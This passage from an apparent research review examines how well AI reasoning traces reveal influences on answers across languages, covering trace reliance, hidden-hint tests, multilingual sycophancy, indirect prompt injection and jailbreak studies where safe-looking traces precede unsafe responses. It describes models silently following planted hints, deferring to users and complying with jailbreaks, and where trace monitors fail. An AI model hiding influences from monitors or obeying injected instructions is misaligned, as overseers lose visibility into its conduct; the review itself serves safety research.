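If the hypothesis is right, scarcity should affect how many answers depend on the trace rather than how strongly each one does. To check this, the researchers counted an answer as affected if its Δlog p was above 0.01, a fall of about 1% in its probability. With a swapped word, the share of affected knowledge answers rose from 4% in English to 35% in Yoruba. The average size of the effect on those answers showed no significant trend.

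This 35% is much higher than the share of answers that flipped, because even a fall from 0.95 to 0.93 counts. On reasoning questions, the share of affected answers also rose as text became scarcer, but about half as fast. Average reliance stayed flat on these questions only because the effects became smaller as they became more common.

Lower certainty might account for part of the rise even if reliance were the same. Halving the odds of an answer lowers a probability of 0.999 to 0.998, which is too small a change to count as affected, but it lowers a probability of 0.93 to 0.87, which easily counts. The models gave a probability above 0.99 to 93% of their English answers and only 63% of their Yoruba ones, so the same disturbance would cross the threshold more often in Yoruba. The knowledge slope barely changed (from −0.16 to −0.14) when the researchers controlled for confidence in groups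 of similar answers, which suggests lower certainty isn't the main cause of the trend in Δlog p. They didn't report the same check for the share of affected answers.

### What confidence explains

If models rely on their traces because they lack knowledge, they should be less confident in the languages where they rely on them more. Resck and colleagues added the average probability of the final answer to the regression to see how much of the slope it explained. In the inserted-mistakes test on knowledge questions, the slope shrank by 87%, from −0.42 to about −0.05 on a standardised scale.

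How much of the slope confidence explains depends on the measure. With Δlog p, confidence looks like nearly the whole explanation, but controlling for it removed only 17% of the slope with Δp and made the slope 31% steeper with the answer flip. Confidence and resource level rise together so closely across the eight languages that a regression can't separate them well.

Confidence also can't explain why reliance follows different trends for factual and reasoning questions. Confidence rises with resource level at almost the same rate for both, so if it were the only cause, reliance should follow the same trend in both.

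Reliance is higher in languages with less confident answers, but within a language it is unrelated to confidence. With swapped words and knowledge questions, the correlation between confidence and reliance was −0.97 across the eight language averages and about zero within a single language, which is a form of Simpson's paradox. For example, Yoruba answers are on average less certain and easier to change than English ones, but uncertain Yoruba answers are no easier to change than certain ones.

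Resck and colleagues argue that a lack of knowledge across a whole language would produce this pattern. Their argument isn't fully convincing, because the hypothesis is about whether a model can recall a particular fact. Even in Yoruba, a model will know some facts and not others, so some link should remain within the language.

Confidence may have failed to show which answers depend on the trace because of how the researchers measured it. They took the probability of the answer after the model had written its trace, when it can be as confident in an answer it reasoned out as in one it could have recalled without a trace. A more direct test would ask each question without a trace to find out which answers the model can recall, then check whether those are the answers that stay the same when the trace contains a mistake. Until someone does this, a developer has no good reason to treat low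 confidence as a sign that a Yoruba trace affects the answer.

### How well the finding holds up

Missing data is the most serious weakness. A generation counted as valid if it contained a trace, in any language, and an answer in the required format. The share of valid generations fell from 97% in English to 60% in Swahili and 35% in Yoruba. Among valid answers, accuracy fell from 67% in English to 31% in Yoruba, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The valid Yoruba answers may also be unusual in ways that affect how much they depend on the trace.

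The losses were very uneven. In Yoruba, 69% of Qwen's generations were valid, 53% of Gemma's, 13% of Llama's and 4% of Aya's. Aya therefore had only about 50 valid Yoruba answers across eight subjects. The regression gives every average the same weight, so an average of a few Aya answers in Yoruba counts as much as one of up to 250 in English. Equal weighting prevents the models with the most valid answers from dominating the result, but it also gives very noisy averages a lot of influence.

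Qwen, the model with the most complete Yoruba data, showed the weakest link between resource level and reliance on the written reasoning. On knowledge questions, the correlation was 0.04 for Qwen, compared with −0.36 for Llama, −0.49 for Aya and −0.51 for Gemma. Qwen's correlation was −0.18 with Δp and −0.19 with the answer flip, so a weak trend may exist. Sparse data can't fully explain the trends in the other models, since Gemma's was strong even though over half of its Yoruba generations were valid.

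Resck and colleagues repeated the analysis on stricter selections of their data. With swapped words, the results were:

| Data included | Knowledge slope | Reasoning slope | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All valid answers | −0.16 | 0.01 | −0.17 |
| Only answers that were right | −0.08 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| Only traces in which one word changed | −0.10 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Averages of at least 30 answers | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
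| Gemma and Qwen only | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.06 |

The knowledge slope stayed negative throughout and lost significance only for correct answers. The difference between the knowledge and reasoning slopes was no longer significant in the last three rows. The comparison with reasoning questions was meant to rule out other explanations. Without a clear difference, some other feature of Yoruba and Swahili could be making all of their traces easier to disrupt.

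Edit quality is another concern. Qwen2.5-14B changed a single word, as instructed, in 67% of English traces but only about half of the Bengali and Swahili ones. Some of its Swahili edits rewrote or cut off most of the trace. The checks measured only how much of the text had changed, not whether the new word was an antonym. Replacing the trace with dots avoids these problems because it needs no second model. It also gave the most robust difference between facts and reasoning, significant in 19 of 21 versions of the analysis.

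The trend depends heavily on Swahili and Yoruba, so it needs testing in more languages, especially ones with more text than Yoruba but less than Bengali. The choice of questions may also contribute to the trend. They come from a largely Western-centric English test, and a model may lack some of the answers in Yoruba because Yoruba texts rarely discuss the subjects tested.

The models were also small, and their traces were at most 2,048 tokens long. If the Reliance Hypothesis is right, the effect should be smaller in models that can recall more facts. A frontier model that can recall most of these facts in Swahili would depend on a trace only slightly more in that language than in English.

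### Why more reliance may not help a monitor

Resck and colleagues suggest that monitoring may be most informative in low-resource languages, where developers test it least. If so, tests in English would underestimate how much traces reveal in those languages. The suggestion is reasonable as far as the answer's reliance on the written reasoning goes, but they consider only cases where a trace exists.

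Out of 100 knowledge questions in Yoruba, about 35 would produce a valid trace and answer, and a swapped word would affect about 12 of those answers. In English, 97 would be valid and about 4 would be affected. This is a rough estimate, because the 35% also covers reasoning questions. More answers would still depend on the trace in Yoruba than in English, but a monitor would have no complete record to check for the other 65 Yoruba questions, compared with 3 in English.

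A model can also rely on only a small part of its trace. When R1-Qwen-32B copied a wrong number from the last sentence of a Swahili trace, the preceding steps still pointed to a different result. A monitor that followed those steps would have mispredicted the model's answer.

An answer might depend on wording that makes no difference to the meaning a reader takes from the trace. In the tests by Resck and colleagues, paraphrasing flipped 16% of answers, twice as many as swapping a word, and produced the steepest knowledge slope. Lanham and colleagues designed paraphrasing to preserve meaning, so by their reasoning a changed answer is a bad sign. Resck and colleagues treat their paraphrases as damaged traces because so much of the text changed. But a good paraphrase also changes much of the text, and their similarity measure compares characters, so it can't show whether the meaning survived.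 If the meaning did survive, answers in low-resource languages depend more on exact wording, and a monitor could judge two traces to be equivalent when they lead the model to different answers.

A trace can also affect the answer without revealing what influenced the model. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, added hints to English questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. They then gave the model the question without the hint, along with a trace that a judge model had classified as not mentioning the professor. For all three small models and all three question sets, this made the hinted answer more likely than the model's ordinary trace did. The judge missed about two-thirds of mentions when checked against the researchers' own labels, so some of these traces may have mentioned the professor. The others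 passed on the hint's influence, but a monitor would have seen only an argument for the option the professor favoured.

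## Whether the reasoning reveals what influenced the answer

Researchers can plant a hint in the prompt, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, so that they know at least one influence the trace should mention. In English, models differ greatly in how often they mention such hints. The few studies in other languages measured different things and reached different conclusions, so they can't show whether disclosure is worse in languages with less text.

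### How the hint test works

A hint test compares two runs of the same question. Suppose a model answers B. The researcher then adds "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" and runs the question again. If the model still answers B, there is no influence to disclose. If it now answers C, it has followed the hint, and the researcher checks whether the trace mentions the professor. The disclosure rate is the share of followed hints that the traces mention.

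Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, count a hint as followed only if the model's answer changes to the hinted one when the hint is added. The model might have given that answer anyway, so researchers need a run without the hint for comparison. A monitor in ordinary use doesn't have that run, so it has to judge from a single reasoning trace and its answer whether something in the prompt swayed the model.

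Even with both runs, an answer can change by chance. This matters little when a model can answer the questions reliably, but the small models in the previous section were close to guessing in Yoruba. Suppose a model follows the hint on 100 Yoruba questions and mentions it in 50 of those traces. It guesses on another 400 questions, each with four options, so about 100 of its new guesses will match the hinted answer by chance. The hint didn't influence those guesses, so we wouldn't expect their traces to mention it. The test would count about 200 followed hints, with no mention of the hint in 150 of the traces. The model would appear to fail to mention 75% of the hints it follows, when the true figure is 50%.

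In the 2026 forum post *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot reduced this problem by keeping only questions the model answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. This roughly halved how often Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to follow hints that take some working out. In Yoruba, the same filter would discard most questions and keep the ones easiest for the model.

### Disclosure in English

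The usual reference point is a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which Young (2026) describes and extends in *Lie to Me*. According to Young, the study added six kinds of hint to English multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace can still be incomplete.

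Those two models are now old, and disclosure rates vary much more among later ones. Young put the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, or about 29% of runs with a hint. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

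Disclosure also varies with the kind of hint. Across all 12 models, Young found the lowest disclosure rates for hints that appeal to consistency (35.5%) and for those that appeal to a user's opinion (53.9%). Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Even within English, then, the disclosure rate for one kind of hint doesn't reliably predict the rate for another.

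A monitor also has much less to go on if it reads only the final answer. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young concludes that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in what they tell the user. But models may leave the hint out simply because final answers are short and usually present a solution rather than how it was reached. A keyword search also can't easily distinguish "the professor is right" from "the professor is wrong".

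It is also hard to judge whether a trace has acknowledged a hint. In an earlier comparison that Young cites, three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall disclosure rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints based on a user's opinion, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. These traces were in English. A ten-point difference between English and Swahili could come entirely from a judge that misses acknowledgements in Swahili.

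### Following a hint and hiding it

The number of silent cases, in which a model follows a hint without mentioning it, depends on two rates:

silent cases = prompts × share followed × share of followed hints that are hidden

"Hidden" here means only that the trace doesn't mention the hint. It doesn't imply that the model meant to conceal anything. Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 prompts with a hint in each of two languages:

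| | Followed | Hidden, as a share of those followed | Silent cases | Disclosed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 10% | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| Language B | 30% | 60% | 180 | 120 |

The model discloses a larger share of cases in language B, but it also leaves more than twice as many undisclosed there. A monitor that catches every disclosed case and nothing else would detect 20% of cases in language A and 40% in language B, but it would miss all the undisclosed ones. A study that reports only one of the two rates can't show which language is safer.

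Dhoot measured how often 11 models, including some from 2026, followed hints and how often they left those hints out of their reasoning, and found no clear relationship between the two rates. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but omitted them about as often as the average model. GPT-5.5 omitted hints most often but followed them only moderately often. The tests used just 60 questions per model, and another language model judged whether each trace mentioned the hint, so small differences between models may not mean much.

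Emmons and colleagues, who tested only Gemini models, found that models hide their use of simple hints but not of hints that require computation. Dhoot's main purpose was to check this finding. A simple hint was an answer in the question's metadata. A complex hint had to be worked out, for example "the correct answer is the letter (X + D) mod 4", with A as 0, B as 1 and so on. If X is 23 and D is 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to C. All 11 models silently followed simple hints more often than chance would explain. They silently followed complex hints hardly more often than chance, and when they did use one, they generally wrote out the calculation.

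Models may disclose complex hints partly because they can't decode them without writing, but they also often write out their working when they don't need to. In a second experiment, Dhoot compared how well models decoded hints with and without a trace. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply numbers of several digits without writing anything down, yet the share of hidden hints stayed below 30% across all the models and puzzles. Dhoot thinks models may have picked up this habit of writing out their working in training, so it may not last.

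An ordinary hint in Yoruba might behave like a complex one. A model that reads Yoruba poorly may have to translate the professor's statement in its trace before using it, and the translation would reveal the hint. This is only a guess, since Dhoot's tests weren't multilingual. It also wouldn't apply to hints in metadata, which looks much the same in any language.

### Whether following rises as text becomes scarcer

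Two 2026 studies measured how readily models defer to users in different languages, which is similar to measuring how often they follow hints. Neither examined whether reasoning traces disclosed the user's influence.

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, found that models agree with users more in languages with less text. They tested six models with 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages. For each prompt, they wrote one reply that endorsed the user's view and one that refused or disagreed, then compared the per-token probability the model assigned to each. The models didn't have to write anything, so their poor grammar in a language couldn't affect the result.

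The 38 languages fell into three groups: high-resource, low-resource (including Tamil and Hindi) and "zero-shot", meaning languages such as Khmer and Lao that are almost absent from the data used to train models to follow instructions. The rate of agreement was higher in zero-shot languages than in high-resource ones, by 11.1 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, 36.4 in Sarvam-M and amounts in between in the other four models. The gap was no smaller for safety-critical topics than for neutral ones, at 19.8 and 18.2 points respectively in Qwen2.5-7B.

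The pattern was weaker for the low-resource group. Gemma 3 12B agreed only 0.8 points more often in these languages than in high-resource ones, and Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, agreed 1 point less often. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that the languages in a model's training matter more than its size.

Preferring one prepared reply to another is weaker evidence than following a hint. A reply that endorses the user's view may repeat more of the prompt's words, and a model with a poor command of Khmer may assign a higher probability to repetition than to disagreement. Some of the increase could therefore reflect weak language ability rather than deference.

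Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, tried to separate ignorance from deference. They asked three models multiple-choice questions in six languages, then pushed back with remarks such as "Most people disagree with that answer. Are you sure?" A model that abandons a correct answer has given in to the pushback, but one that abandons a wrong answer may never have known the right one. When Llama 3.1 8B abandoned an answer, it was usually a wrong one, and these cases made up about 41% of all its trials.

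Qwen2.5-7B showed the opposite of the pattern that Shah and colleagues found. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, it abandoned 64% of its correct answers in English and only 10% in Japanese, although it was most accurate in English. GPT-5.4 mini abandoned correct answers much less often overall, and its rate varied less between languages. Better knowledge of a language therefore doesn't always make a model harder to sway.

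None of the six languages is low-resource, so these results don't refute those of Shah and colleagues. But developers can't assume that models follow hints least in English. The results also suggest that a rise in hint-following in Yoruba could have two causes. The model may be unable to answer the question itself, in which case it needs better knowledge of Yoruba, or it may be able to answer but defer to the hint, in which case it needs to resist pressure better. Prompts that made the models reason step by step or through English helped more with both problems than prompts that told them to stick to their answers.

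### Disclosure in other languages

Onyame and colleagues (May 2026) studied chain-of-thought monitoring across languages, and their work is described here second-hand. Madhusudhanan writes in *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026) that the study covered 13 languages and found substantial fragility under linguistic distribution shift. Resck and colleagues write that almost none of the study's reasoning traces mentioned the hints.

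Neither description gives disclosure rates by language. If nearly all the English traces also failed to mention the hints, the finding would mostly reflect the models or the hints rather than the scarcity of text. The descriptions also omit how often the models followed the hints, so readers can't work out how many times a model followed a hint without mentioning it.

A Persian study, also reported here second-hand, suggests otherwise. According to Resck and colleagues, Yazdani and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge the faithfulness of reasoning traces, and the scores depended more on the dataset and the model than on the language of the prompt. However, the judge could assess only whether a trace appeared to support its answer, not whether the model had used the trace. If a model picks C because of the professor and then writes a sensible argument for C, the judge would probably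 rate the trace as faithful. Similar scores in two languages could therefore mean that the traces are equally faithful or that they justify their answers equally well.

Madhusudhanan obtained the most encouraging result using a different kind of test, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that a model reads as part of its task, such as a web page or an email. He wrote eight scenarios, each in English, Tamil and Tanglish (romanised Tamil), and ran the resulting 24 attempts on Sarvam-105B with its reasoning switched on. Without seeing the model's final answers, he then labelled each reasoning trace by whether it stated an intention to follow or ignore the planted instruction.

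The model's stated intention matched what it did in all 20 readable traces. In 17, the stated intention was to ignore the instruction, and the model completed its proper task. In the other three, it was to follow the instruction, and the model did so. Of the remaining four attempts, three had an empty trace and one returned no response. One attempt with an empty trace was a fourth successful attack, so reading the traces could have caught at most three of the four successful attacks.

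In two of the three successful attacks with readable reasoning, the model recognised that the instruction came from an untrusted source but followed it anyway. A monitor that treated such wording as a sign of safety would have missed both attacks.

The perfect match included only three successful attacks with readable reasoning, so it can't tell us how often stated intentions would match outcomes in general. One person labelled all the traces, and the model ran each prompt once. Results from samples this small can easily change, as they did within the study. In the first four scenarios, attacks succeeded in 1 of 11 attempts with reasoning and 5 of 12 without, so reasoning seemed to protect the model. In the next four, they succeeded in 3 of 12 with reasoning and 2 of 12 without.

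The results are also weak evidence about the effects of scarce training data. Shah and colleagues class Tamil as low-resource, but Sarvam's M model handled low-resource Indian languages well in their tests, and the 105B model may too. Madhusudhanan recorded the language of each trace but doesn't report how many were in Tamil, so some of the agreement may come from English reasoning about Tamil prompts.

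His results and the account of Onyame and colleagues can both be right because the two tests influence the model in different ways. A planted instruction calls for a specific action that conflicts with the model's task, so a model that reasons at all is likely to discuss which to do. A hint only favours one of the answers the model was already considering, so the model can choose that answer and write an ordinary argument for it without mentioning the hint.

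### Incomplete and unfaithful traces

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace can omit a hint without being unfaithful, because a model's internal computation involves many influences at once and a short text has to leave most of them out. In their view, the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as false.

Researchers repeated the standard test on small models in English, and at least 80% of the traces failed because they didn't mention the hint. The researchers then replaced each failed trace with an ellipsis. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. The answers that changed had depended on their traces, even though those traces never mentioned the hint.

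They also tested whether models would mention the hint if they had more chances. If an omission is a matter of limited space or chance selection, another attempt at the same question might include the hint. They generated 128 responses per question, kept the n responses that followed the hint, and counted the c traces among them that mentioned it. The probability that at least one of k randomly chosen traces mentions the hint is

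faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor's hint, Gemma-3-4B reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. For hints in metadata or in a visual pattern, extra attempts made almost no difference in these three models. The larger Qwen3-32B improved with all three kinds of hint, though most with the professor's.

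This measure can give a model a high score even when few of its traces mention the hint. If 100 responses follow the hint and 10 of their traces mention it, faithful@1 is 10%, but faithful@16 is about 84% for the same traces. Zaman and Srivastava argue that such increases show incompleteness, because accidental mentions should raise the score for every kind of hint, and the score didn't rise for every kind. That is reasonable evidence about why traces omit hints. But a monitor normally gets one trace per answer, and in this example it would find no mention of the hint in nine out of ten traces.

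A developer could generate extra traces for important decisions and have the monitor read them all. This would take more compute, and each extra trace could cause another false alarm. It would also help least with metadata and visual patterns, which models hardly ever mention, however many traces they generate.

The objection is a good reason not to conclude that a model's reasoning was a sham just because its trace doesn't mention the hint. It does less to change the risk, because a monitor that needs to know about the professor misses the case whether the model left out the hint to deceive or to be brief. Token limits could make omissions for brevity more common in Yoruba, but Zaman and Srivastava tested only English.

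### How high reliance and low disclosure can both be true

The claim that models rely more on their traces in low-resource languages is compatible with the report that traces in many languages almost never mention hints, as Resck and colleagues point out.

Suppose 100 Yoruba answers follow the professor's hint. When a researcher changes a word in each trace, 70 of the answers change, so reliance on the trace is high. But only 5 of the original traces mention the professor, so disclosure is low. In a typical trace, the model might argue that a festival belongs to a certain religion because of the month in which it falls. The professor's opinion led the model to that argument, which led it to the answer. Changing the month therefore changes the answer, even though the trace never mentions the professor.

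Conversely, a model might fully disclose what influenced its answer while relying little on its written reasoning. For example, it might write "the professor says C, and I agree" and then answer C however the researcher changes the rest of the trace.

Low disclosure hinders a monitor less when the danger is visible in what the model plans to do. If an agent writes "I will send the file to this address", a monitor can stop it without knowing that a planted instruction supplied the address. The monitor does need to know the cause when the plan itself looks normal, as when a model recommends a medicine because an advertisement in its source material favoured it. Greater reliance on the trace makes the first kind of danger easier to predict, but it doesn't help with the second unless the trace also mentions the cause.

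## When the reasoning recognises a danger and the response ignores it

A model can recognise in its trace that a request is dangerous and still comply, as in the earlier example of the poison recipe. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes a similar pattern in reasoning models generally, where the model recognises that a request is highly risky and doesn't excuse the user's motive, but gives the harmful advice with a warning.

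A monitor that reads only the trace and treats recognition of the danger as a sign of safety will let the harmful response through. Flagging every trace that mentions a danger would catch these cases, but it would also flag proper refusals, which often start with the same observation. A monitor that also reads the response can tell the two apart, but only if it understands the response's language, which may be Nepali even when the trace is in English.

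A trace can also contain harmful content when the response is safe. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, Qwen3-8B sets out detailed ways to evade a drug test in its trace and then refuses to help. A monitor that reads only the response would miss these instructions, although anyone with access to the trace could read them.

### Safe traces before unsafe responses

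Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, measured how often a safe trace comes before an unsafe response. They tested two open reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-12B-it, in English and six other languages. They class all six as "non-high-resource", even Chinese, which has plenty of text. Their prompts were jailbreaks, which try to get a model to do something it should refuse. The attack success rate is the share of prompts for which the response serves the harmful purpose, as judged by GPT-4o. These are the percentages on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts:

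| Language | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: safe trace, unsafe response | Gemma: attack success | Gemma: safe trace, unsafe response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.8 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Chinese | 9.2 | 2.5 | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| Korean | 14.9 | 3.8 | 8.3 | 5.4 |
| Thai | 13.3 | 2.9 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| Afrikaans | 15.6 | 4.8 | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| Bengali | 15.9 | 5.7 | 11.1 | 6.7 |
| Nepali | 27.6 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 3.8 |

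Both models had the fewest mismatches in English. Outside English, the rate didn't simply follow the amount of text, since Gemma had nearly as few mismatches in Nepali as in Chinese.

Across the six other languages, about 27% of Qwen's unsafe responses and 58% of Gemma's followed a safe trace. A monitor that read only the traces would miss these responses, even if it judged every trace correctly. Gemma was the safer model, but its unsafe responses were harder to detect from its reasoning.

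These shares are approximate and probably overstate how often a model recognises a danger and ignores it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues' instructions for judging a trace count it as safe if it refuses the request or merely contains nothing unsafe, so a trace that never mentions the danger can pass as safe. If an unsafe response follows such a trace, the monitor misses it, as it does when the trace refuses, but the model has not ignored a danger it recognised.

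On a second set of prompts, AdvBench-X, Qwen's reported mismatch rate reached 14.0% in Nepali and was zero in English. The Nepali figure needs checking because all of Qwen's mismatch rates on this set are multiples of 1/315, which fits the 315 prompts per language in MultiJail. Gemma's rates fit a set of 520 prompts.

### Giving the model its English reasoning

Models might respond less safely in Nepali because a Nepali prompt leads to worse reasoning, even when the reasoning is in English. To test this, Zhang, Yu and colleagues replaced the trace a model had written for each Nepali prompt with the one it had written for the English version, then had the model write a new response.

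Average attack success across the six languages hardly changed. It fell from 16.09% to 16.03% for Qwen and from 8.41% to 7.99% for Gemma. In the maths experiments by Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, swapping the trace greatly affected accuracy.

Comparing these results with those for the English prompts shows more clearly where the problem lies, because the traces are the same. With the English traces, Qwen responded unsafely to 27.9% of the Nepali prompts, compared with 11.8% of the English ones. But it did slightly better in Chinese and Thai than in English, and its unsafe response rate in the other three languages was only 3 to 4 percentage points higher. Gemma's results are more consistent. With the same traces, its unsafe response rate was between 6.0% and 10.8% in the six languages, compared with 4.8% in English.

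So at least some of the gap arises after the reasoning. The experiment can't show exactly where, because the prompt and the response both change language. A model might give too much weight to the Nepali prompt, or it might be worse at refusing in Nepali. An unchanged average could also hide changes in individual responses, if about as many became unsafe as became safe.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues think that models use their reasoning traces less when they respond in languages other than English. As a model writes each token, its attention mechanism draws information from earlier tokens. The researchers estimated what share of that information came from the trace, then subtracted the share in each other language from the share in English to get what they call the think gap score. Higher scores generally went with higher attack success, though not in every case. The paper also gives a mathematical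 argument that connects the score to safety. The argument assumes that the trace pushes the response towards safety and that this push is weaker outside English, so it isn't independent evidence for either assumption.

Switching off specific neurons gave stronger evidence. The researchers ran the same prompts with reasoning on and off, and looked for neurons that strongly affected the response only when there was a reasoning trace. Silencing these "safety think neurons" raised attack success on MultiJail from 15.5% to 31.1% for Qwen and from 7.9% to 51.8% for Gemma. Silencing the same number of random neurons in the same layers raised it by less than 2 percentage points in both models. The safety think neurons clearly matter for safety when a trace is present, but it is less certain that they carry the trace's warning to the response, since they may also have other functions.

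### Training the response to agree with the trace

The training method in *ACTR*, short for "aligning cross-lingual thoughts and responses", rewards a model when its trace and response agree. For each of 4,200 prompts (700 harmful requests in six languages), the model writes eight trace-response pairs. GPT-4o-mini labels each trace and each response as safe, unsafe or invalid. A pair earns a reward of 1 if both parts are labelled safe or both are labelled unsafe, and 0 otherwise. Training makes pairs that score above their group's average more likely and changes only the safety think neurons.

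This worked well on the safety tests. Average attack success on MultiJail fell from 15.5% to 1.6% for Qwen and from 7.9% to 1.7% for Gemma. In Swahili, which was not among the training languages, it fell from 62.9% to 1.3% for Qwen and from 8.3% to 3.5% for Gemma.

The improvement is too large to come only from models acting on the dangers they recognise in their reasoning. Before training, safe traces followed by unsafe responses made up 3.8% of Qwen's outputs on average across the seven languages. Correcting all of them would have lowered the attack success rate by about 4 points, but the rate fell by nearly 14. Training must also have made the traces safer or taught the model to refuse after an unsafe trace. Most traces may have been safe from the start, which would have made refusing the easiest way to earn the reward.

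Choosing the right neurons made little difference to attack success, which fell to 1.9% for Qwen even when the researchers trained random neurons with the same reward. But training random neurons raised Qwen's refusals of safe requests from 4.4% to 52.0%, while training the selected neurons raised them only to 6.4%.

Closer agreement between the trace and the response would make the trace a better guide for a monitor, even when both are unsafe. But the reward also depends on how a judge rates the trace, so a model could learn to write traces that satisfy the judge without becoming more informative. Zhang, Yu and colleagues didn't test a monitor before or after training. They illustrate the better agreement with examples but didn't repeat the mismatch measurement.

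In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, Al Sahili ran a smaller experiment to test whether safety training works better when its example traces are in the user's language. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and already reasoned in the language of the prompt. On one test in five languages, its average safety rate was 37% without safety training and 66% after training on English examples. Translating the example prompts raised the rate to 80.5%, and translating the traces as well raised it to 82.6%. Al Sahili concludes that translating the traces matters, but most of the gain over English-only training came from translating the prompts. An automated judge scored the responses, and a two-point difference on a single small model may not hold up elsewhere.

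### Separating the model, the language and the prompt

The largest of these studies, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found that models aren't always least safe in low-resource languages, although Qwen's 62.9% in Swahili suggests that they are. The study tested 16 commercial models from five families, with up to four settings for how random their output is, making 61 configurations. Each configuration responded ten times to 315 MultiJail prompts in each of ten languages, and GPT-5.2 graded the roughly 1.9 million responses. The study didn't examine traces.

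A failure rate alone can't show why a model fails more often in Swahili. The model may be weak in Swahili, all models may be, or a few prompts may be unusually hard to handle safely in that language. Zhang, Patel and colleagues separated these causes with item response theory, a method that examiners use to estimate a student's ability and a question's difficulty at the same time:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

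The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The other terms are:

- θ, the model's general safety
- δ, the adjustment to that model's safety in a particular language
- β, how hard the prompt is to answer safely in English
- γ, the extra difficulty of the language for all models
- τ, the extra difficulty of that prompt in that language
- α, how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones

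In English, δ, γ and τ are zero. Suppose a model has θ = 2 and a prompt has β = 1 and α = 1. The probability of a safe response in English is σ(1), or 73%. If δ is −0.2, γ is 0.3 and τ is 0.5 in Swahili, then θ + δ and β + γ + τ are both 1.8, and the probability falls to σ(0), or 50%. Of the drop from 1 to 0, the prompt accounts for 0.5, the language for 0.3 and the model for 0.2.

Adding 0.3 to γ and subtracting 0.3 from every τ in Swahili would give exactly the same predictions, so the equation alone can't determine how much of the difference belongs to γ and how much to τ. The researchers therefore picked 40 prompts that behaved similarly across languages and kept τ close to zero for those. This selection is imperfect. In a simulation with realistic differences between languages, 27% of the chosen prompts behaved differently across languages when half of all prompts did. This makes the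 estimates of τ less certain than the plain failure rates.

Some of the largest values of τ came from bad translations. In one Bengali prompt, a question about stealing a car had become a question about warming one up. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall variation in τ. Javanese and Swahili had the largest shares of prompts that were unusually hard for the language.

Repeated responses to the same prompt also varied more in low-resource languages. A model that refuses a Javanese prompt once may comply on the next attempt, so a test with one response per prompt can easily miss a failure.

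### Models that are less safe in English

English was the least safe of the ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. These configurations come from only six of the 16 models, so they aren't 22 independent examples. GPT models often showed the expected pattern, with the most failures in Swahili or Javanese.

Grok accounts for most of the effect. Its configurations responded unsafely to 22.0% of English prompts, 14.7% of Swahili ones and 12.3% of Bengali ones. The gap was widest in the versions without reasoning, which have no trace to monitor. They responded unsafely to 35.4% of English prompts and 18.8% of Bengali ones, compared with 10.0% and 6.8% for the reasoning versions. DeepSeek responded unsafely to only about 3% of prompts overall, so its reversal is based on few unsafe responses.

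A model can look safe in Bengali because it didn't understand the request. Zhang, Patel and colleagues checked Grok for this and found signs of incomprehension in about 2% of its responses in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Excluding those responses changed the failure rates by less than a percentage point.

The reversal appeared again in XSafety, another set of prompts, where English was the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations. But eight of the Grok configurations no longer showed it and eight GPT configurations now did, so which models are less safe in English depends partly on the prompts. Translation may also matter, because a jailbreak written in English may work less well in Bengali, which could make English look less safe than it is. The researchers consider this unlikely, partly because XSafety's creators built their set differently. But those creators used machine translation,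 so XSafety could have the same problem.

### Refusal in four African languages

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reached a much bleaker conclusion about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English questions, then rewrote each one to suit local usage. The researchers gave both the corrected translations and the rewrites to Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

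They calculated the probability that a model would produce a standard refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or the Swahili "Samahani", rather than a refusal rate from graded responses. The average probability was 1.05% for the direct translations and 1.15% for the localised versions. From this they conclude that the models fail to begin a refusal in over 98.8% of cases.

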